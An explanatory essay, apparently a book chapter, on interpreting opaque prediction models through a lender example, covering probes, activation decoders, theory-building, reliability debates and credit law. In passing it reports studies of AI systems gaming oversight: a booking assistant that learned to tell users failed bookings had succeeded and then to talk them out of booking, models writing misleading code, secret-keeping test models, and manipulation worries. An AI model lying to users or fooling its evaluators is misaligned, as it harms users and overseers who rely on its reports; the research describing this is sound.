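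The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted most of their reasoning but thought the plan would sacrifice too much usefulness. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want rules out at best half of the remaining possibilities, so narrowing a million behaviours down to one takes at least 20 such facts. A very useful system would need a great many such facts, and a system that knows that much about what people want already understands people well. Shah therefore expected systems without this knowledge to be much less useful. He thought they would matter mainly if developers could hold back from building the most useful systems, through strong global coordination or because one developer was far ahead.

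A system also learns about people from being overseen. A physics system that gets feedback only on whether its predictions came true might learn little about the people who built it. If they also comment on how it reasons, which could make it safer, their comments will reveal how they think. In a later discussion, Shah and Garrabrant agreed that this was a real drawback for a physics system. Shah thought it would make almost no difference to a sales system, which would have to model people anyway.

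By then, Garrabrant had come to put more weight on a different reason for avoiding models of people. Someone inspecting a system might be able to tell whether it was thinking about physics or people, but it would be much harder to tell whether it was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on thinking about how to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder when a system's intended task is close to manipulation. He also supported steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

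Even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of puzzles, which reveal something about their designers. Today's leading language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including reviews, arguments and complaints, so it is too late to keep information about people out of them. The proposal is still practical for some narrow systems, such as those that predict how proteins fold.

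It can't apply to a behavioural model as a whole, because the lender wants its network to model people. But the lender may not need the network to model loan officers as well as borrowers.

### Hiding the reviewers

The lender could leave its officers' own accounts out of the training data and remove their names and comments from customer files. If it trains a reporter on their marks, it could also hide which officer will mark each answer. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. With names hidden, the reporter couldn't learn that one officer never looks at cash withdrawals, but it could still learn that most officers trust a tidy file.

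Christiano examined this approach in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). A model that knew nothing about people could not reuse such knowledge to simulate a grader, but he thought some information would inevitably leak through things people have made. The questions and marks used to train a reporter also reveal how people see the world. He was uneasy about any method whose safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system, and preferred methods that would work even if it understood people well.

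Engineers could try to keep the first network ignorant of the officers by training a second network to extract facts about them from the first one's internal calculations, and penalising the first whenever the second succeeds. A commenter on Christiano's essay noted that the second network might learn the facts for itself during training, in which case its success would not show that the first network contains them. If the engineers prevent this by limiting the second network's time or computing power, the first may be able to encode the facts in a form the second cannot extract.

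### Checks that do not rest on judgement

A second committee with the same blind spots would approve the same bad designs, so an approved design would still be good only one time in seven. A check whose mistakes are independent of the committee's would help much more. If it also passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, it will pass 81 of the 90 good designs that the committee approved and 54 of the 540 bad ones, so 60% of the designs that pass both reviews will be good.

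For a lending rule, such a check could be a trial on randomly chosen loans, judged by whether they are repaid. For a program, it could be a large set of tests not used in training. Claims about a customer's hidden motives have no comparable check.

An automated check is not necessarily independent of the model it checks. The two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment were fully automatic, but models trained on them still wrote programs that misled people. Models trained on actual correctness gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. An incomplete check is therefore most useful when it is not used for training.

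An AI judge has the same weakness. Williams and colleagues also trained a booking assistant whose tool always failed, and it learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through. When a second language model removed conversations it considered harmful from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

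Reading the model's internal activations does not depend on how convincing its answers are, but a method that catches one kind of error may miss another. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On their own programming model, the adapted detector was little better than guessing.

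Even a check that isn't used in training becomes less independent each time the engineers act on its result. If a bad version of a system has a 10% chance of passing, and the engineers respond to each failure by making another bad version, the chance that one of the first seven passes is 52%. The lender could save some trial loans for a final test, but it would need new ones each time a version failed and the engineers used the results to revise it.

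## Turning an opaque model into an account people can read

The lender can try to describe in words what its network has learned by examining the numbers inside it. Or, without examining those numbers, it can use the network's forecasts to find out what a readable model, such as the old scorecard, misses.

### Probing for distress

A probe is a small, simple model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Suppose the lender wants to know whether its network encodes financial distress. The records have no label for distress, so staff phone 2,000 customers and ask about their finances. The engineers run each customer's history through the network and save the activations at one middle layer, say 500 numbers per customer, as a list *h*. They then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

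$$P(\text{distress}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

fits the answers of 1,500 of these customers, and they test the formula on the other 500. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information correlated with distress. But the network forecasts default, and distressed customers default more often, so the probe may be detecting only default risk. Suppose 250 of the 500 test customers are in distress and another 25 have money but are careless about payments. A probe that labelled every high-risk customer as distressed would be wrong only about those 25, so it would be 95% accurate. The engineers can check for this by testing the probe on just the distressed and careless customers, where a probe that detects only risk would do no better than guessing.

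The lender also needs to know whether the network uses the information. The usual test is to change the activations and see what happens to the forecast. The engineers take a customer who is not in distress, replace *h* with

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

where α sets the size of the push, and run the remaining layers on *h*′. If the network uses what the probe found, the forecast should rise, from about 2% towards 20% in the earlier example. A push of the same size in a random direction should do much less. Kenneth Li and colleagues used the same kind of test to show that their Othello network relied on its representation of the board.

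Even this test can mislead, because pushing along a direction that meant only "likely to default" would also raise the default forecast. A network that also predicts customers' transactions allows a better test, since a push towards distress should lower its predicted restaurant spending, while a push towards carelessness should not. If a push has no effect, the network may still be using a second representation of distress that the push did not change.

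### What chatbots encode about their users

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for the estimates that the chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B makes of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Probes applied after a prompt asking the model about the user were 94 to 98% accurate. A second set, applied at the end of the user's message, was 91 to 96% accurate, and the researchers used this set to change the estimates and so steer the chatbot's answers. A later workshop paper by the team, *What Kind of User Are You?*, reports similar directions in the internal activations of several chatbots.

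These accuracies are less impressive next to a crude baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a method that uses no language model and only counts words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the conversation.

| User's attribute | Probe on activations | Word and letter counts |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

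The users in these conversations were role-played, and their wording revealed what kind of user each was meant to be, so the accuracies can't establish whether the chatbot has a model of its user. The steering is better evidence, since word counts can't explain why altering the activations changes the answers. But the steering may simply have made the chatbot favour words associated with, say, wealthy users.

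Probing is much harder when conversations reveal less about the user. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) describes probes on two models, Gemma and Llama, for two conversation datasets. The probes beat guessing the most common group in only some of the later layers, and Gemma's probe for education failed to do so on one of the datasets. Asking a model directly was no more reliable. Kimi K2.6, a frontier reasoning model, scored 33.0 on education, while always naming the most common group scored 59.7.

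Some of what a probe finds makes no difference to what the model does. In the experiments in *It's How You Ask* (2026), users signed their messages with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could detect which kind of name was used with up to 71.7% accuracy, but the names had no effect on the model's answers, although the style of the message did. An auditor who had only the probe might have concluded that the model treated users differently because of their names.

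*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that models' internal estimates of a user's expertise varied with the user's race and gender, while the reading level of the models' answers largely didn't. This may be harmless, but the estimates could affect other features of the answers that nobody measured.

### Asking questions in words

A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. Newer methods train one language model to describe another's activations in words, so an engineer can ask any question about them.

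Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, copied a Llama model and gave the copy, called the decoder, the original's activations followed by a question. To get examples with known answers, they gave the original an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by a user message. They saved the activations from the user message and trained the decoder to say how the assistant would talk. They often withheld the activations from the instruction because the decoder could have copied the answer from them.

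In one test, the original model impersonated one of 25 scientists. The decoder's answers were enough to identify the scientist 92% of the time, about 19 points better than GPT-4 did from the written conversation. Across six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency, the decoder was on average 32 points more accurate than linear probes, although a probe did better on athletes' positions.

Pan and colleagues also tested the decoder by adjusting the original model so that the decoder would describe it as unbiased. The share of sentence pairs in which the model favoured the stereotyped version fell from 64.3% to 60.9%, which would not be expected if the decoder's answers were unrelated to how the model works. However, the drop is small, and it supports the decoder's answers in general rather than any particular one. Pan and colleagues accept that the decoder may hallucinate, because nobody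 has the true answers for activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders, called oracles, on a more varied set of about a million examples and tested them on models that researchers had trained to keep secrets. One model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For another model, which followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles often guess wrong, and they don't indicate when they are guessing because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty.

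An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the original text from the activations and drawing its answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this problem makes oracles hard to evaluate. Suppose an oracle recovered a customer's transactions from activations in the lender's network and inferred, as a loan officer would, that she was in financial trouble. The lender would learn what her records suggest to a reader, which it could have found out without the network.

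Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. They then gave the models only a person's name and had the oracle answer questions about that person, so recovering the text would yield only the name. The oracles were right about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained open model. The oracles therefore extracted some knowledge that was not in the text, but far too little for a lender to rely on.

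*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a variant that first reduces the activations to a short list of concepts and then answers from that list, so an engineer can inspect the concepts as well as the answer. The variant did better than LatentQA on several tests and could also report users' attributes accurately.

### Descriptions without labelled examples

Decoders and oracles need training questions whose answers somebody knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. One language model writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and a second tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers measure by

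$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where *ĥ*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation and *h̄* the average one. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss a fifth or more of the variation.

The method can reveal things researchers didn't think to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

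The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

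But the descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has processed, and longer training did not make these less frequent. Statements were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm what they find by other means. They also warn that a model may encode some information in a form it cannot express in words.

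Training may explain some of the false statements, because it rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from another, and a partly false description can do that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which the true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This kind of scoring would probably not catch the error if a description said that a customer was borrowing from her brother when she was borrowing from her cousin. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims with several extensions, including using activations from more than one layer. They also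 found that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

None of these tools would work on the lender's network as it stands. Each uses a language model to read the activations of another language model, usually a copy of itself, but the lender's network learned from transactions rather than text. The engineers could train a language model to read the network's activations, but they would need data on customers whose circumstances they already knew. For hidden debts, they would again face the problem of training a reporter on answers that nobody can check.

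### Using the network to improve a theory

The other approach uses the network only as a guide to where the scorecard goes wrong:

1. Compare the two models' forecasts for held-out customers and pick out the groups where they differ most.
2. Keep the groups for which the network's forecasts turned out to be more accurate.
3. Read those customers' histories and look for what they have in common.
4. Add it to the scorecard in a form people can understand.
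5. Test the new scorecard on fresh customers, and start again.

Suppose many of these customers turn out to be delivery workers paid on irregular dates, which the scorecard counts as missed salaries. An employee changes the scorecard's missed-salary line to use total monthly pay instead. Suppose the average loss was 0.340 for the old scorecard, and is 0.328 for the new one and 0.320 for the network. The change has then recovered 60% of the network's advantage.

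Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths set out a version of this procedure in 2020. They compared the theory with the network's predictions rather than with individual outcomes, which are very noisy. If the scorecard gives a customer a 5% chance of default and she defaults, the scorecard may still have been right, since one in twenty such customers should default. But if a more accurate network gave her a 30% chance, the scorecard is probably leaving out something relevant.

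It helps to know beforehand how much a theory's predictions can improve. Liang points out that if a theory already predicts about as well as the data allow, no new formula will improve it, and researchers should measure new variables instead. Existing theory did leave room for improvement in predicting people's first moves in unfamiliar games. In 2019, Drew Fudenberg and Liang reported that they had examined the games where an algorithm predicted these moves correctly and the best existing theory did not. This led them to add a single parameter for risk aversion, which significantly improved the theory's predictions.

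In 2021 Peterson and colleagues did something similar for choices between gambles, using a new online experiment with roughly 10,000 pairs. They began with classical theories and replaced one assumption at a time with neural networks to see how much each assumption reduced accuracy. The largest remaining problem was the assumption that people value each gamble independently of the other. Their final model switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities, and it predicted almost as well as an unconstrained network. But another neural network controls when it switches, so part of the theory is still opaque.

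Tobias Thomas and colleagues later found that some of what these models had learned was specific to the dataset. Even when one gamble was clearly better, the online participants split their choices more evenly than people in laboratory studies did, probably because they chose less carefully. A theory that matches all of a network's advantage on one dataset will therefore also reproduce what the network got wrong about people.

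Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way for an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing experts' ratings. They first used a language model to generate a rule from the data: people pick the product with more good ratings, and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted the data better than the strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur. When Centaur predicted a choice correctly and the rule did not, the person had often followed the best expert against the majority. Binz and colleagues changed the rule to weigh both considerations together, and the new version fitted about as well as Centaur.

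Another solution is to make the network small enough to read. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each trial, to the choices of individual people and animals in six tasks about learning from rewards. They reported in 2025 that networks with one to four units often predicted choices better than the standard psychological models and about as well as much larger networks. If a network has only one or two units, a researcher can plot how its state changes after each reward and read the strategy off the graph. However, these tasks involve a few options and repeated rewards, and one or two numbers are unlikely to summarise a borrower's history as well.

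Computers can also search for the theory. In 2025 Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues had a language model write short programs that predict the next choice in similar tasks. They kept the programs that fitted best and had the model write variations on them. The resulting programs predicted the choices of people, rats and fruit flies better than the best models scientists had written by hand, and researchers could mostly understand them.

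The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used a neural network to find a factor people hadn't thought of in judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. Given only the defendant's mug shot, the network accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. To find out what it was using, the economists generated pairs of faces that differed in ways that changed its prediction, and asked people to describe the difference. The descriptions pointed to two features: how well-groomed the defendant looked and how heavy the face was. Ratings of real mug shots for these features helped to predict the judges' decisions, but accounted for only part of what the network had detected.

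### What a readable account can miss

Ludwig and Mullainathan's method worked because people could see and describe the difference between two faces. The lender's engineers could generate pairs of transaction histories in the same way, but employees might see no pattern in the differences, or each describe a different one. The network may have learned a combination of timing, amounts and shops that has no name. The engineers could invent one, but the name would mean little to a loan officer.

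An account of one network may also not hold for another that predicts equally well. If the engineers retrain their network from a different random start, it may reach the same loss while relying more on grocery bills and less on rent. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point about models in general in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, and add that even a single unit can have several interpretations. They imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A unit that responds to doctors may be detecting the profession or the gender, and we can only tell which by using data that separates the two.

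The lender could train ten networks and trust only the patterns it finds in all of them. This would remove patterns that arise by chance from a network's random starting weights, but all ten networks might still have learned to recognise the same closed factory.

A new scorecard can recover most of a network's average advantage and still leave out the cases that matter most. In the example above, the network's average loss was 0.020 lower than the old scorecard's. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a victim of fraud, and the network's loss for these customers is lower by 1. They account for 0.001 of the difference, or 5%, so a new scorecard could recover the other 95% without improving on the old one for fraud victims.

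### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Experiments suggest that a readable account of a model often doesn't help people see when the model is wrong. In a study of 3,800 participants published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone got the same predictions, but participants were shown either two or eight inputs, and some also saw the formula behind the predictions. Those who saw the short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra information had probably distracted them.

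In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of an AI's answers on tasks that included judging reviews and answering law school admission questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence level.

Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with advice from an AI. In hard mazes, where checking the advice unaided took a lot of work, people followed bad advice less often when an explanation made checking easier. Similarly, a loan officer who reads that a customer missed her rent in March can check the March statement, but has no such way to check a claim that she is probably hiding a debt, even if it is clearly written.

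## When it is reasonable to act on a model nobody understands

The lender may never get a readable account of its network, but it still has to decide what to use the network for. Here, trusting a model means relying on it in proportion to the evidence that it is reliable for a particular use. The lender's records of millions of repayments are evidence that the network ranks ordinary applicants well, so the lender can trust it to do that. The same records are poor evidence about whether phone calls prevent default, so the lender has little reason to trust the network on that question. People disagree about whether evidence of reliability is ever enough by itself, or whether some decisions also require somebody to understand the model.

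### The case that reliability is enough

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, complained that most of his colleagues assumed a simple process behind their data, such as a logistic regression, and then drew conclusions from its coefficients. Those conclusions could be easy to understand but wrong if the assumed process was a poor match for the real one. Breiman preferred to treat the process as unknown and judge models by how well they predicted held-out cases. In one of his examples, predicting which hepatitis patients would survive, logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% and a random forest 12.3%. The medical measurements that mattered most also differed between the two models. Breiman thought the more accurate model gave more reliable information about the disease.

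The bioethicist Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to adopt treatments that trials later discredited. London concluded that where causal knowledge is this patchy, verifying a result can matter more than explaining it. He added that hospitals should use a system only for tasks on which somebody has tested it.

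Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave the position a philosophical basis in 2018 with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing optics. Durán and Formanek listed four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable: checks that the program solves its equations and matches observations, tests of whether results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. The lender can get some of this evidence by testing its network on customers left out of the training data, retraining it from different random starts and keeping records of earlier versions. But the network has no equations to check, and the lender's experts can judge only its inputs and outputs.

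A more recent version of the argument concerns models that stand in for people in experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that chemists find AlphaFold very useful even though it predicts the structures of proteins without modelling how they fold. They argue that an opaque simulator of people could be just as useful to psychologists if it behaved as people do.

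They then tested Centaur on three tasks and concluded that it is not yet good enough. It predicted choices well in the tasks it had been trained on, but when it played alone, its behaviour did not match the human pattern in any of the three. In the first task, someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times, and the better machine becomes the worse one after trial 50. Suppose she notices and switches at trial 54. A program that always predicts a repeat of her last choice gets 98 of the remaining 99 choices right, but if it plays alone, it repeats its own last choice and never switches. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice better than the Llama model it was built from, but on its own it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all.

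In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not reproduce this when it played alone. In the third task, a card-sorting test it had not been trained on, it made many more errors than people do, both in adapting to a new rule and in sticking to the right one. Namazova and colleagues used artificial data for the slot machine test, so that result doesn't compare Centaur directly with people. The earlier result with the spaceship game was more favourable, since Centaur's simulated players resembled real ones. A psychologist could therefore trust Centaur to predict the next choice in a familiar task without trusting it to simulate a whole session of that task.

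### The case for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain such models afterwards. She wrote that an explanation simple enough to read can't match the model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the model. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, a person relying on it has the wrong explanation for one case in ten.

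Rudin also argued that when the data consist of meaningful features, readable models can be as accurate as black boxes. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will commit another crime. She and her colleagues found a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to explain black boxes trained on its loan data, and Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate.

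Her rule was that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate readable model exists. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open what to do when the readable model is slightly worse. It also assumes somebody has looked hard for a readable model. The lender could spend a few months improving its scorecard before deciding that it needs the network. Nubank's small gain over its older pipeline suggests the search could succeed, although that pipeline was only relatively interpretable.

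In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object more broadly to using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and to decide how to treat them on that basis. They list seven recurring problems. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the recorded outcome may not be the one people care about. The population may differ from the training data, and some outcomes may be too hard to predict at all. Accuracy may differ between groups in ways that technical changes cannot fix. The people affected may be unable to contest a decision, and they may change their behaviour to suit the model. They conclude that developers should have to answer these objections before anyone accepts such a system as legitimate.

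Of these problems, only the difficulty of contesting decisions has much to do with opacity. Most of the others would remain if the lender went back to its scorecard. Their argument is therefore mainly against certain uses of prediction, and making the model understandable would not answer it.

Others argue that institutions owe people reasons for decisions that affect their lives, even if those decisions are nearly always correct. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to know how an institution decides so that they can plan around its rules and challenge its mistakes, which she calls informed self-advocacy. If a lender tells a customer only that her score was too low, she won't know that it mistook her cousin's deposits for a loan, so she can't correct the error.

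A good appeals process seems able to catch errors in the data without anyone understanding the network, as a defender of reliability could reply. It seems less helpful for planning, because a customer who wants a mortgage in three years needs to know what to change, and an appeal comes too late. A human loan officer may not give her the true reason either, but the lender can at least publish a written policy and require officers to follow it.

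### How far the comparison with medicine goes

People could test whether aspirin relieved pain without knowing how it worked. The maker of a modern drug usually must go further, giving it to randomly chosen patients with the relevant condition and comparing them with patients who did not get it. The lender's network has passed a different kind of test, which shows that it predicts default under the lender's existing practices. This is more like showing that a blood test predicts heart attacks than showing that a drug prevents them.

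The lender could run a trial like those used for drugs, letting the network set the terms for a random half of new applicants and the scorecard set them for the rest, then comparing defaults and profits two years later. If the network lowered the default rate from 5% to 4.7%, the lender would need about 80,000 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small lender couldn't run a trial that large, but a large bank could, and it would then have good evidence for relying on the network in that use without any explanation.

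A trial of a loan model goes out of date faster than a trial of a drug. The lender may retrain its network every month, whereas an aspirin tablet is chemically the same as it was when the trial ended. Borrowers can also learn what helps them get approved and change their habits, but a patient's body doesn't usually change how it works to suit a drug. The closest case in medicine is probably antibiotics, which stop working as bacteria evolve resistance. Doctors therefore keep checking whether an antibiotic still works, which they can do without understanding its chemistry.

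### Whether acting on accurate predictions helped

Schools in Wisconsin provide evidence about what happens when people act on accurate predictions. From 2012 to 2023 the state's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated middle-school students' chances of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each student, school and district to place students in low-, moderate- or high-risk groups.

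Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions with what happened to about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The scores were too pessimistic about graduation, but they ranked students in roughly the right order.

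The researchers tested whether the labels helped by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The system labelled students high-risk if their estimated chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. Students at 75.4% and 75.6% are almost the same, so if the label led schools to give effective help, graduation rates should jump at the cutoff. Among 1,888 students within about a percentage point of it, the estimated jump was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated effect of the moderate-risk label, compared with the low-risk label, was an increase of 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

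So the labels may have done a lot of good or none. A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimates also apply only to students near the cutoffs, and they can't show how students would have done if the system had never existed.

One possible reason for the uncertain benefit is that schools can't tell from a prediction what to do. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The labels could also do harm. A former student said in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023)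 that calling children high-risk denied them a chance, though this is one person's opinion and not a measured effect.

Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating, White students typically got a score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that used the ranking to help the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have helped White students before non-White students who needed help just as much.

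Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, test scores and other individual facts were only weakly related to graduation. They argue that the state could have raised graduation by at least as much if it had chosen whom to help using only facts about schools and districts. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring helped only students failing mathematics, schools would need to know who those students were.

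The results of a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools in three states were slightly more encouraging. According to Perdomo and colleagues, chronic absence fell a little after a year, but suspensions and the share of students with low grades did not change. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that these systems can also reduce course failure.

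None of this depended on whether anyone could read the models, since a fully readable system with the same accuracy would have given schools the same list of names. The study gives the lender a reason to ask what it would do differently with a better forecast before paying for one.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing to use opaque models can also put people at a disadvantage. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on some easily measured number. Because it would use up everything it couldn't measure, its software would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would eventually struggle to hire anyone. He expects that people who act only on what they can check will similarly lose to AI systems that use knowledge nobody can interpret. He presents this as a danger, not as advice to trust such systems, because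 a system that outcompetes people may be pursuing something they don't want.

In the earlier example, a lender that can't tell distressed borrowers from the rest has to charge everyone enough to cover an 11% default rate. If a rival's network can identify the safe borrowers, the rival will offer them cheaper loans and they will leave. The first lender is then left with borrowers who default 20% of the time but pay a rate meant to cover 11%.

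The example exaggerates the pressure, because no real network separates borrowers perfectly. A lender that ranks borrowers slightly less well will lose only some of the safe ones. Christiano's story also doesn't clearly favour the network. The network is trained to predict repayment, which is easy to measure, so a lender that followed it blindly would resemble his imaginary company. The lender might make more money each quarter while losing the goodwill of customers it had treated badly. The argument is stronger for opaque knowledge that helps with things nobody can easily measure, but that difficulty also makes it hard to check that a model has such knowledge.

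### What the law requires of the lender

In both the European Union and the United States, the law requires the lender to tell rejected applicants something about why it rejected them, though the lender doesn't have to understand its network completely.

The leading European ruling, from February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because they had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company in this position must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used, but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take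 the matter to an authority or court, which will weigh both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could do this with an opaque network by changing the customer's history and running the network again. The lender probably couldn't avoid the duty by having an officer sign off on each decision, because the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

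The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. Developers must document these systems, use suitable data, test their accuracy and make sure lenders can interpret the output. Lenders must assign competent people to oversee them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties until December 2, 2027.

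In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official *Comment for 1002.9* requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored and to include every principal one. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

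For a scorecard, the comments suggest comparing the rejected applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. If she got 10 points for payment history where they averaged 30, and 15 for length of residence where they averaged 20, payment history is the main reason. A network doesn't assign points to separate factors. The engineers could remove one item from her history at a time to see whether her forecast changes, but this can miss the real reasons. Suppose the network's forecast is a 20% chance of default for anyone with a late fee, a missed salary or both, and 5% for anyone with neither. If she has both, removing either one leaves her forecast at 20%, so neither appears to matter.

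The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a model's opacity was no defence for failing to give specific reasons, and that lenders who approximated the model's reasons afterwards had to be able to check the approximation. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents. But according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the Bureau did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice. The law and regulation behind the circular still require specific reasons.

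A change in federal regulation also makes it less risky for a lender not to know what its network has learned. A network can pick up a stand-in for race, such as a pattern of shops, without anybody intending it. Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, used to refer to liability for practices with unequal effects on protected groups. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that an April 2026 rule removed this reference, and that Regulation B now covers such stand-ins only if somebody designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people. The change took effect in July. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that it does not affect state laws or the separate federal law on housing, which covers mortgages. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking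 Update* (2026) reported that a legal challenge was still under way in August.

Some states require more. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes.

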